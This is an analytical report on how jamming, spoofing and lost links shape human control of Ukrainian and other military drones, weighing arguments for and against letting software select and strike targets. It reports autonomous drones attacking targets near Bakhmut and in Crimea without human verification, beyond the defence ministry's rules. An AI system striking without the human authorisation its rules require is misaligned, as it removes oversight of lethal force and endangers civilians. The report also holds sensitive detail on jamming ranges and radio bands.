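# Human judgement and autonomy in uncrewed military systems under electronic warfare

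## How uncrewed systems are controlled, and what electronic warfare does to them

An uncrewed system is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with nobody on board. It may be steered remotely by a person, by its own software, or by both. Armies use uncrewed systems to watch, carry supplies, lay mines and strike. The war between Russia and Ukraine has made them common. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre that draws on 38 interviews, puts Ukraine's output of small strike drones at 4.5 million in 2025.

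Most uncrewed military systems depend on radio. Electronic warfare is the use of radio energy to block, deceive or locate an opponent's signals, and the defence against this. Some people would let software do more of the pilot's work when contact is lost, so that the mission can continue. Others reply that a person's judgement matters most when contact is lost and data are doubtful, even if requiring it means that some missions fail. Much of the disagreement depends on technical facts, beginning with what a drone needs to fly and hit a target.

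### One drone, from launch to target

The most familiar weapon of the war in Ukraine is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small four-propeller aircraft whose pilot wears goggles that show live video from its camera. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes in detail how these drones fly. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 on an FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its sorties.

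About a quarter of the drones never took off, usually because the radio receiver or the video transmitter had failed. The receiver takes in the pilot's stick movements over the control link, and the transmitter sends the camera picture back over a separate video link. Even when both worked, the team needed a free channel. In a busy sector, as many as a dozen teams competed for a handful of frequencies, and a team could wait half an hour for its turn.

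The drone flew to a target that might be 10 kilometres from the pilot. It had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial unit (a device that tracks movement by measuring acceleration and rotation). The pilot had only the drone's camera to steer by, and found the way by knowing the terrain and listening to a navigator, who watched the same video alongside pictures from reconnaissance drones. A human did all the target recognition and aiming. In good conditions, about 15 minutes passed between the request and the strike.

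By Jajcay's count, 43 percent of sorties hit the intended target and detonated. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. The team's own side jammed about 3 percent without warning, and signals from other drones ruined at least 3 percent more. Radio interference therefore ended more than a third of the flights. These figures come from one team in one sector and are biased in both directions. They exclude missions that the team declined because of interference, weather or faults. Counting those missions would lower the success rate to between 20 and 30 percent. But the figures also include flights that commanders insisted on when enemy jammers were almost certainly running.

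Bigger drones rely on more equipment. Many use satellite navigation, in which a receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Long-range strike drones follow routes planned in advance, often with more than 1,000 waypoints, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. This study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers. Some long-range strike drones can also find their position without satellites by comparing sensor readings with stored images of the ground.

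### Jamming, terrain and friendly interference

Jamming means transmitting noise so that a receiver can't pick out the signal. It depends on how strong the noise is relative to the signal at the receiver. In open air, radio power falls with the square of distance, which favours a defender whose jammer is close to the drone. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 200 metres from it. The jammer is 50 times closer, so its noise arrives 2,500 times stronger than the pilot's commands. This is why small portable jammers can work. CSIS describes Russian ones that protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, along with much larger installations that jam over long distances. A drone approaching one of the small jammers can fly undisturbed for most of its journey and lose the pilot's signal in the last few seconds.

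What the pilot sees depends on whether the control link or the video link fails. The control receiver is on the drone, so noise near the target can block the pilot's commands while clear video keeps arriving, and the drone stops responding. If the video link fails, an analogue picture dissolves into static, while a digital one tends to freeze or go black. Some equipment helps the pilot notice interference. VGI-9, a targeting module widely used in Ukraine, displays signal strength and the signal-to-noise ratio on the pilot's screen. When the ratio reads around zero or below, the noise is about as strong as the signal or stronger.

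Hills and buildings can cut a link even without enemy interference. A drone that descends behind a tower block loses its line of sight to the pilot, and even on open ground small obstacles weaken the signal as the drone gets low. Jajcay's colleagues sometimes dealt with this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping that inertia would carry it in after they lost control, though this is not much use against a target such as a doorway.

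Drone pilots also face interference from their own side. Ukrainian infantry and vehicle crews often carry small jammers, and have switched them on whenever they heard a drone, without waiting to learn whose it was. Two drones on the same channel also disrupt each other and usually crash.

Drone makers have responded by changing the link. Molloy reports that FPV drones mainly used the 868 and 915 megahertz bands in 2023, then spread across about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, a wider range than the jammers along the front could cover. Newer digital links also hop between frequencies, which makes them harder to block and eavesdrop on. Anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could watch the old analogue video and see where the drone was heading. Transmitters also reveal their position and attract fire, so crews keep their antennas away from the pilot.

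A more drastic fix is to replace radio with a fibre-optic cable. The drone unreels a hair-thin fibre behind it that carries commands and video, and no jammer can affect that connection. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, with reports of 40 to 50 since. The spool is heavy, though, and the cable catches on trees. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, Russian fibre drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers brought them down with shotguns. Within the cable's range, the pilot keeps control until impact despite jamming, so jamming alone does not force anyone to hand decisions to software.

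### Missing data and false data

Degraded data is sensor or position information that is missing, late, noisy, contradictory or false. Delay alone can spoil an attack. CSIS lists signal delays of two to three seconds among the difficulties FPV pilots face, and a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 28 to 42 metres in that time.

The most important distinction here is between missing and false data. When a jammer drowns out satellite signals, the receiver reports no position. This is a nuisance, but it also serves as a warning that a pilot or a program can react to. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver processes as a true one. The receiver keeps reporting a position as steadily as before, but the position is wrong. Nothing on the screen reveals the error, and the autopilot steers the drone towards the wrong place. To detect spoofing, the system needs an independent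 source to compare with, such as a camera image matched to a map. A mismatch shows that one of the two is wrong, but not which one.

Events in the Baltic states in 2026 may be an example. On 7 May two Ukrainian drones hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia, 40 kilometres from the Russian border. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them from targets in Russia. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, called this the strongest public confirmation so far that Moscow uses the tactic, but it is also the explanation that suits Ukraine best. In December Estonia's defence minister was more careful, listing human or technical errors in setting routes as possible causes alongside electronic or physical Russian interference, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace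 39 times* (2026). One of the 39 entries into Estonian airspace came on 11 November, a night when at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026) in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*. That drone had first crossed Lithuania and Latvia, and three weeks later the minister still had no confirmed explanation. A pilot or an onboard computer in mid-flight will find it harder to tell a planning mistake from a false signal than officials who have weeks to investigate.

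### On land and at sea

Terrain causes more problems for ground vehicles than for aircraft. A ground vehicle's antennas sit close to the soil, so any rise or wall can block the signal, and its software has to cope with mud, ditches and rubble. However, a ground vehicle that loses contact can stop, whereas a small quadcopter may fall out of the sky. A stationary vehicle is easy to destroy or capture, but stopping gives a person time to restore the link. Even fibre causes trouble on the ground. One of Molloy's interviewees described discarded cable around Pokrovsk winding itself into the running gear of vehicles until they halted.

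A boat can wait too, though it drifts, and on open water it has few landmarks to steer by. Landmarks are plentiful near the coast, but satellite navigation is also at particular risk there, according to MarineLink's *Voyant Demos GPS-Denied Navigation on Autonomous Vessel for UK MOD* (2026). In the demonstration, a British company's software estimated an uncrewed boat's position in the Solent, off southern England, by comparing live radar returns with stored maps. The company was showcasing its software to a customer, so the demonstration is evidence that the method can work, but not of how often it does.

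CSIS found that autonomy on land and at sea was well behind autonomy in the air. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry, but the operation was not autonomous because people steered the machines by remote control.

### In, on and out of the loop

A function such as navigating or striking is autonomous if humans give it no input while it runs. Calling a whole drone autonomous can be confusing, because some of its functions may be autonomous and others manual. It is clearer to ask whether a specific function, such as the drone's navigation, is autonomous.

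Two Ukrainian weapons divide control between a person and software in opposite ways. The Lyutyi, a long-range drone that Ukraine uses against oil refineries, can fly parts of its route by itself, but a person mainly steers the final approach. With an FPV drone that has VGI-9, the pilot flies it to the area, searches for a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. Software then steers the last stretch, which engineers call terminal guidance.

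Three phrases describe a person's role in the use of force. With a human in the loop, the system uses force only after a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and strikes targets without anyone authorising the strike, watching or being able to intervene.

Writers do not use these phrases consistently. CSIS describes Ukrainian practice as "human-in-the-loop" and explains that operators can override autonomous functions, which this report calls "on the loop". The difference matters under jamming because an operator can override a drone only while the link works, but an authorisation given before the link fails remains in effect. The FPV drone with a locked target stays in the loop in this sense, because a person chose what it would hit. But at 60 kilometres an hour it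 takes 18 seconds to cross the last 300 metres, and if a jammer covers that stretch, nobody can call the drone off when a civilian walks into view.

### Why definitions of autonomous weapons differ

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without fully agreeing on what they are. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) sort existing definitions into two groups. Under the "standard" view, which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", in the US Department of Defense's wording. This definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so it covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems. It also covers missile interceptors and even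 landmines.

On the "demanding" view, an autonomous system must have something closer to a mind. Britain's defence ministry used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition for this reason. They also criticise an academic definition that requires a weapon to change its own internal states, and perhaps its own rules. They argue that nobody could test such a weapon well enough to field it lawfully, so the definition settles the legal debate in advance.

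The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons a rule would cover. An FPV drone that locks on to a target its pilot picked falls outside the US definition, because the pilot selected the target. The US definition would cover a system that the Ukrainian company ZIR told CSIS it is developing, which would fly, find targets and attack them independently. The old British definition probably would not, because spotting tanks in a search area doesn't require understanding a commander's intent. Ukraine had no formal definition when CSIS did its interviews, and people there often said "autonomous" when they meant "uncrewed".

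In 2026 the UN's group of government experts arrived at wording for lethal systems that is close to the American text but adds that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad as well, because a weapon built to attack only equipment can still kill, for example when debris from its target falls on an inhabited area. They propose a simple base definition, to which drafters add what their purpose requires: how much autonomy, in which functions, against people or objects. The base definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time, "if properly functioning". This condition keeps a weapon under the rules even when it malfunctions, which seems wise for machines that routinely operate under jamming.

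They have a good reason for naming the functions, because software that tracks a target a person has identified raises fewer worries than software that finds the target and leaves a person to track it. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, make a similar complaint about the term "military AI". They distinguish software that finishes an attack after a weapon loses its operator from systems that are autonomous throughout an engagement, since an objection to one may not apply to the other.

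### What "more capable" means

People who favour more autonomy often say it makes drones more capable. "More capable" can mean four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

It can mean more hits per sortie. This is the easiest to count, but the result depends on which missions are included, as the gap between Jajcay's 43 percent and the figure with declined missions shows. A hit rate also does not measure usefulness. Most of that team's sorties went against targets that another weapon had already struck, and fewer than 10 percent were strikes that only an FPV drone could have made.

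It can mean faster action. A trained mortar crew can reliably put rounds on a target in under five minutes, compared with Jajcay's 15.

Ukrainian commanders told CSIS that they most want to reduce losses on their own side, because they are short of soldiers and would like to take them out of direct combat. Autonomy is one way to do this, and remote control from farther away is another. Molloy describes pilots who fly interceptor drones from Kyiv or Lviv, far from the front.

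Finally, it can mean hitting fewer wrong targets, such as civilians, friendly troops or decoys. There is little data on this. CSIS's key findings cover hit rates, costs, training time and the range at which software recognises a target, but not how often strikes hit the wrong target.

These aims can also conflict. Waiting for a second look takes time. Locking on from a kilometre away, well outside a small jammer's range, should raise the hit rate, but the pilot then has to choose the target while it is still small in the picture. If the pilot chooses wrongly, better guidance makes the drone more likely to hit the wrong thing.

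## Three views on taking people out of the loop

When jamming cuts a pilot off from a drone, three things can happen. The mission can end because the drone stops, turns back or crashes. The drone can carry out a decision that a person made earlier, or its software can make the decision. Officials, soldiers, scholars and drone makers disagree about how often an army should let the software decide, and some of them stand to gain from the answer.

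### Remove the person wherever possible

The simplest case for weapons that choose their own targets is that jamming can cut their radio links to human operators. In *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines* (December 2024), Swope, who studies aerospace security at CSIS and used to work for the CIA, argues that no protection against jamming lasts, because each side keeps getting around the other's latest equipment. A defence that works one week may fail the next, and sometimes the jammers will win. An army therefore can't count on having a person available to tell soldiers from civilians on every mission. Soldiers who lose contact with their commanders can keep fighting, but "if remotely operated machines are cut off, they do not work". Swope concludes that the United States needs machines that can decide what to destroy and whom to kill, even in ambiguous conditions.

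Swope also argues that an army whose drones need radio has a reason to leave some frequencies clear, because heavy jamming would ground its own drones too. If Russia and China field drones that fight without radio, they lose that reason and can jam as much as they like. An army that still depends on remote control then suffers most. This argument works even if autonomous drones are worse than human pilots at choosing targets, because they only have to be better than drones that nobody can steer.

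Militaries have long used weapons that strike without a person approving each strike. Swope's examples include naval mines, heat-seeking missiles and the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships. These react to one kind of signal, such as that from a metal hull or a hot engine. Newer systems use sensors to build a fuller picture and classify what is in it. One of them, an American system called Bullfrog that shoots down drones, can run with a human in the loop or with full autonomy. Swope would use full autonomy only where battlefield conditions call for it, a more cautious position than the essay's title suggests.

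Swope concedes that autonomous weapons will make mistakes, but argues that people make them too, that a machine doesn't act out of revenge, and that software might even be more predictable. Swope gives no error rates for people or machines, and predictability can also be a weakness when an enemy is trying to fool the sensors. Ten drones running the same software may all make the same mistake about a decoy, while ten pilots looking at it may disagree.

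The comparison with soldiers is also incomplete. A soldier who loses radio contact still has the judgement that led the army to trust them with a rifle, while a drone has only its sensors and software. The dispute is over whether those are good enough.

### Ukraine's aim and the reasons for it

In Ukraine, the case for removing people is mostly about keeping them alive. Its best-known advocate is Mykhailo Fedorov, who was digital minister when he told RBC-Ukraine, "We need to get UAV [uncrewed aerial vehicle] operators off the battlefield" (*Drones on the battlefield should be controlled from any city*, 2025). In the first of two steps he described, pilots would still make the decisions but could control their drones from any city in the country. The second step, full autonomy, would take those decisions away from people and was "probably a matter of years".

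Fedorov's language has grown bolder since. A film shown at one of his talks in October 2025 promised a front line held by robots instead of people, according to Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*. He became defence minister in January 2026, and four months later told The New York Times, in *Enter the killer robots*, that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and would protect the countries that had them. President Zelensky dismissed him in July (Michigan Public, *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle*, 2026). Two weeks later Fedorov told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that the dismissal might slow the programme but would not stop it. He thought sensors, automatic gun turrets and drones could replace most front-line infantry. By September he had started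 a project called "Army of Robots", which Mukhina (2026), in *War's next tech leap*, describes as an effort to put machines in the deadliest roles.

One reason for this aim is that Russia hunts drone pilots. Rubicon, an elite organisation that Russia's defence minister set up in August 2024, attacks drone crews and supply routes well behind the front. Its units locate pilots partly by tracing radio signals, according to RFE/RL's *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops*. A pro-Kremlin website that tracks Rubicon's strikes reported that, by September 2025, more than 25 percent had targeted drones and another 15 percent had targeted radar, communications and electronic warfare equipment.

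The most striking loss figure comes from Rob Lee, an American military analyst who often visits the front. He said a Ukrainian brigade had reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators at one location in a week. That figure is an upper limit, and it comes without a headcount or separate figures for killed and wounded. A battalion commander near Kostiantynivka told CNN that his unit had lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment within a week of facing Rubicon. Both reports show how severe losses can be, but neither gives a loss rate for the army as a whole.

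Rubicon had roughly 5,000 people in spring 2026, up from about 1,450 a year earlier, according to *Inside Rubicon* (2026), an analysis from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the American think tank where Lee works. The analysis also finds that Rubicon lowered its recruitment standards to grow this fast and took crews away from ordinary regiments.

Another reason is the shortage of soldiers. When Fedorov took over the defence ministry, he told parliament that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and 2 million people were wanted for evading mobilisation, according to The Kyiv Independent's *2 million Ukrainians evading mobilization, another 200,000 soldiers AWOL* (2026). *Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 Cipher Brief article on human control in Ukraine, puts front-line units at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength and some at 30 percent, but gives no source for these figures.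 It adds that wounded soldiers wait one to three days for evacuation, while military medicine aims for one hour.

Machines have taken over some of the dangerous work. In late 2025 Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days, while people steered them from safe places and reloaded them every 48 hours. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reported more than 30,000 ground-robot missions in October 2026, against 7,511 in January. That total includes deliveries and evacuations, so it measures how often a machine went where a soldier would have gone, not how many decisions software made.

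Machines cannot solve all of the shortage, because better software will not bring back any soldiers who leave because of bad commanders or missing equipment. In the same speech to parliament, Fedorov also complained of bureaucracy, Soviet-style management and interrupted supplies, according to ClickOrlando's *Ukraine's new defense minister reveals scale of desertions* (2026).

Danger to pilots is a good reason to steer drones from farther away, as interceptor pilots in Kyiv and Lviv already do, but a weaker reason to let software choose targets. Steering from farther away doesn't prevent jamming, because the pilot's commands still have to cross a last stretch of radio near the front unless a cable carries them. It also doesn't save much labour. Rubicon's FPV teams have three or four people each, and moving a team to another city doesn't make it smaller. Autonomy is attractive because it could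 solve both problems. If a drone needs neither a link nor a pilot's full attention, the same number of people can send out more drones, and a jammer can't stop them by blocking their commands.

Fedorov told Kramer that drones inflict about 95 percent of Russian casualties along the front. If the figure is right, it is strong evidence that drones are effective, but not that autonomy is, because most Ukrainian systems still have a person in or on the loop.

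Ukraine has nevertheless tested weapons with nobody in the loop. Fedorov described a drone that picks its targets without any radio connection to a pilot and has made test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* recounts an earlier case, near Bakhmut in 2024. The drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that ten quadcopters, with no video and no control link, flew into an area with instructions to attack whatever they detected. People later sent other drones to look and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. Kokhanovskyy's word is the only evidence for this. Even if his account is accurate, it shows a drawback of operating without a link, because nobody saw the strikes and the crew had to work out what the drones had attacked from what was left on the ground. The defence ministry's rules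 still prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets, so these tests went beyond what the rules ordinarily allow.

Fedorov has a personal stake in the programme. It made him popular, and 72 percent of Ukrainians in one poll opposed his dismissal. He also told Kramer that if he moved to the private sector, he might join a company working on the drone tested in Crimea. His opponents have interests too. Fedorov says lobbyists for the arms industry, including suppliers of artillery shells, helped bring about his dismissal. As minister he had raised the share of weapons spending that went to drones and other new technology from 60 to 90 percent. But some of the criticism comes from experienced generals, who call his ideas naive, and from soldiers who say his team doesn't understand trench fighting.

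### Keep human judgement central

In *Autonomy is not intelligence*, Vito Tomasi describes much the same battlefield as Swope but reaches the opposite conclusion. The article is sponsored content. Tomasi is managing director of the British arm of Quantum Systems, a drone maker and a client of Business Reporter, which produced the piece for The Independent's website.

Tomasi writes that lost links and degraded data are normal on the battlefield in Ukraine. A fully autonomous system that does well in a controlled setting may still fail when circumstances change in a way its designers did not expect. People cope better because they understand context. A pilot who knows that refugees used a certain road that morning might look more carefully at a truck there. Software would not have that information unless someone had entered it. Removing the person can make a system look more advanced but leave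 it less able to deal with ambiguity.

Tomasi wants software to filter video, maps, alerts and sensor readings and pick out what matters, because they arrive faster than anyone can follow. Software should also handle tasks that need speed or repetition. People should supply context and judgement when a situation is complex or unclear, and stay responsible for the result.

But unclear situations and lost links often occur together, so a drone that signals for help under jamming may get no reply. Tomasi does not explain what the drone should do then. The article also gives no results from tests or combat to show that people do better with bad data. Its conclusions are convenient for a company that sells drones to European armies, since Tomasi asks for continued investment and faster, more flexible regulation. The argument may still be right, and two scholars had already made a more careful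 version of it.

### Prediction and judgement

Avi Goldfarb, a management professor at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international security, apply an idea from economics to war. When something gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, so cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that machine learning has lowered the cost of prediction, which makes good data and clear human judgement more valuable, though both tend to be scarce in war.

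Goldfarb and Lindsay set out the reasoning in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), which divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from the information at hand, which includes recognising an object in a picture as well as forecasting. Judgement is deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. In war this means setting goals and limits, such as which targets matter and how much harm to civilians would rule out a strike.

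A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows the difference. Suppose that software puts the probability that a vehicle is an enemy truck at *p*, and that otherwise it is a civilian one. Call the benefit of destroying an enemy truck *B* and the harm of destroying a civilian one *H*. On average, a strike does more good than harm if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

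The software supplies *p*, but people have to supply *B* and *H* because these depend on what people value. If a commander counts the harm as nine times the benefit, the drone should strike only when *p* is above 90 percent. If another commander counts it as nineteen times the benefit, the threshold is 95 percent. With the same camera images and a *p* of 92 percent, the drone would strike under the first commander and hold fire under the second.

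Once a commander has settled these values, a machine can apply them thousands of times. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that such tasks suit automation, as long as people can define in advance exactly which conditions call for which action. Where every case is different, a person has to judge each one. They compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, so software could handle the whole process, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient.

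They then sort tasks by how good the data are and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Electronic warfare moves a task from the left column to the right. Take an order to destroy any enemy truck in a marked area. Software might carry this out well with a sharp picture and a reliable position. If the picture is blurred or the position false, the order is as clear as before, but the drone may apply it to the wrong vehicle or in the wrong place. Suppose the software reports a 92 percent probability that a vehicle is an enemy truck, but only 60 percent of the vehicles it rates this highly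 really are. If the commander counts the harm of a wrong strike as nine times the benefit of a correct one, these strikes do six times as much harm as good on average. The commander's values were reasonable and the software followed them exactly, but it put the wrong probability into the formula.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to exploit this. If software becomes good at solving one problem, a clever opponent will change the problem, which they can do by using tactics missing from the training data, tampering with the data, or presenting targets that are morally harder to attack. Lindsay (2023) adds in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI companies work in a peaceful world under the rule of law, and that success there may be a poor guide to performance in combat. He recommends AI for routine uses, including personnel systems, administration, logistics and repairs (quoted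 in Mind Matters' *Study*).

This is a strong argument against assuming that better software makes people unnecessary, but a weaker argument that a drone needs a person on a live link. If judgement means setting values and limits, a commander can exercise some of it before launch. The authors accept this when conditions are easy to define. They doubt that war offers many such conditions, but a marked area containing only enemy armour may be one.

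Their table also compares people and machines that have the same poor data, but under jamming the person may have much worse data than the machine. When an FPV pilot's goggles go black, the drone's own camera could still provide more information about the next two seconds than the pilot has, however good the pilot's judgement. A person's advantage in handling ambiguity is useful only if some information still reaches them.

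Another limit is that the paper dates from 2020, when nearly all of AI's successes could be described as prediction from data. Models have since become much better at working with vague goals and unfamiliar problems, so the share of military judgement that only people can manage may be smaller than it looked then. The commander still chooses what to value, however capable the software becomes.

Goldfarb disclosed as a possible interest that he is chief data scientist at a non-profit organisation that helps start-ups, some of which want to sell to the defence industry. This connection would, if anything, give him a reason to be more enthusiastic about military AI than he is. He also co-wrote *Prediction Machines*, the book that supplied the framework for the argument.

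Some Ukrainian drone commanders also have doubts. Robert Brovdi, who heads the country's drone forces, has warned of the risk of losing control over military AI, according to *Автономність без контролю* (2026), a report from the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал. Yurii Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone brigade, calls it an illusion that drones could fight without infantry. He expects people to determine the course of the war for at least another five to ten years, according to 24 Канал's *Основной капитал* (2026), partly because uncrewed systems need specialists to run them. Both men lead drone crews, so they know the work well but also have a reason to insist that crews matter.

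Human control may also disappear without anyone deciding that machines are ready. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will end human targeting completely. Swope's point about jamming shows how this could happen. If one side can fight without radio, the other will be under pressure to do the same, even if it doesn't trust the software.

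### Divide the work by function and tempo

The Cipher Brief rejects the choice between a person in every loop and a person in none. Its article begins with the practical problem that an army can formally keep a person in the loop who can no longer check anything, because targets may arrive too quickly or there may be too many of them.

The main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that searches drone and camera footage for enemy equipment. It can identify up to 12,000 targets a week, or one every 50 seconds around the clock. Avengers only identifies targets, and people still check them and decide which deserve scarce ammunition. But tired analysts may start to approve whatever the software proposes, and then their approval adds little. The likelihood of this depends on how many analysts share the work and how much time each one has, but the article doesn't give either number. It cites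 Gaza as a place where this has already happened, but doesn't measure how common it is in Ukraine.

UNITED24 Media quotes a harsher version of this criticism from Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war. Hoskins calls the human-in-the-loop framework "a nonsensical argument" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. His argument would be a reason to give up on supervision altogether, whereas The Cipher Brief would reserve it for decisions where a person has time to think.

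The Cipher Brief's example at the fast end is Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot. In a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than letting the system fire under rules that people set beforehand. The United States already permits weapons of this kind for urgent defence if an operator supervises them. Decisions with serious political or ethical consequences are at the slow end, where The Cipher Brief argues that people should remain a real bottleneck, even if this takes longer.

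Armies would have to put the division in writing, stating for each type of mission, such as air defence or long-range strike, whether a person is in, on or out of the loop, why, and what they are giving up in speed or survival or accepting in risk of escalation. They would also limit how many urgent alerts one person can receive and require the software to show its reasons and confidence level. If operators approve nearly everything when they are busy, commanders should treat this as a warning sign rather than proof that the software is good. Responsibility would begin with the commanders who decide what a system should aim for and the designers who decide where people fit in, and would no longer rest mainly on the last person to press a button.

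This is the most workable of the proposals, partly because it makes armies admit where human control has become a formality. But its two main examples are relatively easy. An interceptor aims at a machine with nobody on board, so a wrong shot will usually do less harm than a wrong strike on a vehicle. And few people would let a computer make a slow decision with grave political consequences. Many drone attacks fall between these cases. An FPV drone closing in on a vehicle has seconds to act, and people may die if it is wrong.

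Tempo is also a poor guide to what should happen when the link fails. A long-range drone's mission is slow enough for a person to think carefully, but the drone may fly for hours without contact. The article mentions jamming mainly as a reason to automate navigation, and does not explain what should happen to a slow, weighty decision when the person who should make it cannot reach the drone.

Another problem with using tempo to decide what to automate is that armies partly create the tempo themselves. Analysts face 12,000 possible targets a week because software finds that many. An army that buys more drones and faster targeting software will face more decisions that people can't make fast enough, and can then cite this as a reason to automate them. The Cipher Brief's limit on alerts would help, but a commander under attack has a motive to raise that limit.

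The Cipher Brief publishes opinion by national security professionals. This article advises people who buy and run military AI, and assumes they will keep doing so. Many of its recommendations, including placing teams of AI specialists in military units and giving officers more AI training, would also create more work for experts in the field.

### Where the views part

The disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. Swope would keep a person in the loop where conditions allow it, and Tomasi accepts automation for speed and repetition. Both could probably live with an interceptor that fires under supervision. They differ most over attacks on people and vehicles after the link has failed, and that dispute depends largely on five questions:

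1. **Does autonomy raise success under jamming?** Swope's argument needs it to. A fair test would compare an autonomous drone with the best available alternative, such as a pilot using a fibre-optic cable, and not only with a drone that has lost its pilot.

2. **Can machines read degraded data?** To hit the right thing, a drone has to know where it is and what it is looking at. Tomasi, Goldfarb and Lindsay all expect machines to struggle when the data are poor or an enemy has tampered with them.

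3. **Can a machine tell when its data are too poor to use?** If it can, it could hold fire, and bad data would lead to more failed missions but fewer wrong strikes. If it can't, clear instructions from a commander offer much less protection.

4. **Is human supervision real?** An army gives up little by removing a person who approves everything. It gives up a lot by removing one who regularly catches errors.

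5. **Can people exercise judgement beforehand?** If a commander can set the targets, the area and the limits before launch, some human control survives the loss of the link. Goldfarb and Lindsay's doubt is whether anyone can foresee enough of what a drone will meet in war.

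## Whether onboard guidance raises hit rates under jamming

By late 2025, terminal guidance had become fairly standard on Ukrainian FPV drones, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) reported that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules to front-line units by the end of that year, although drones under full human control were still far more common. Units would be unlikely to keep using a module that never worked. It is harder to establish how much the modules add to what a pilot could do without them, because the people who publish hit rates have different reasons for counting and don't all count the same thing.

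### Why the last stretch is the one to automate

According to CSIS, targeting software in combat recognises a target from about 1 kilometre away on average, well outside the 200 to 300 metres that a small Russian jammer covers. A drone that locks on at that distance and flies at 60 kilometres an hour keeps its link for another 42 seconds before it reaches the jammed zone. It then crosses the zone steering by its own camera, so losing the link no longer stops it.

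The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, makes a module in which one algorithm tracks the target in the camera image while another flies the drone. A neural network updates the target's outline as it moves. Simpler systems track a patch of pixels and can lose a truck when it drives into shadow or under trees.

Onboard guidance also removes the radio delay, which lets a fast vehicle move several lengths before the pilot's correction takes effect. The drone's software reacts to the current camera image. Even without jamming, it should therefore help against moving vehicles and in the last metres above the ground, where hills and buildings often block the pilot's signal.

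The New York Times describes one attack that comes close to a controlled comparison, because the drones had the same target and faced the same jammers. Near the village of Borysivka, a Ukrainian pilot tried twice to hit a building where a Russian drone team had moved in, and jammers stopped both drones. Another pilot then flew a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The pilot and navigator checked the building against a map and locked on. The drone lost contact during its descent but still hit an outside wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone, and a building is about the easiest thing a drone can lock on to.

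Onboard guidance can't help a drone that never gets within sight of its target. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a review for the Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko cites a Ukrainian manufacturer's complaint that Russia had placed its jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, so pilots had trouble holding the link from launch onwards. VGI-9, the targeting module that displays signal strength to the pilot, partly addresses this with a mode that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone leaves the interference. This works if the drone can cross the jammed area and the pilot can regain the link on the other side.

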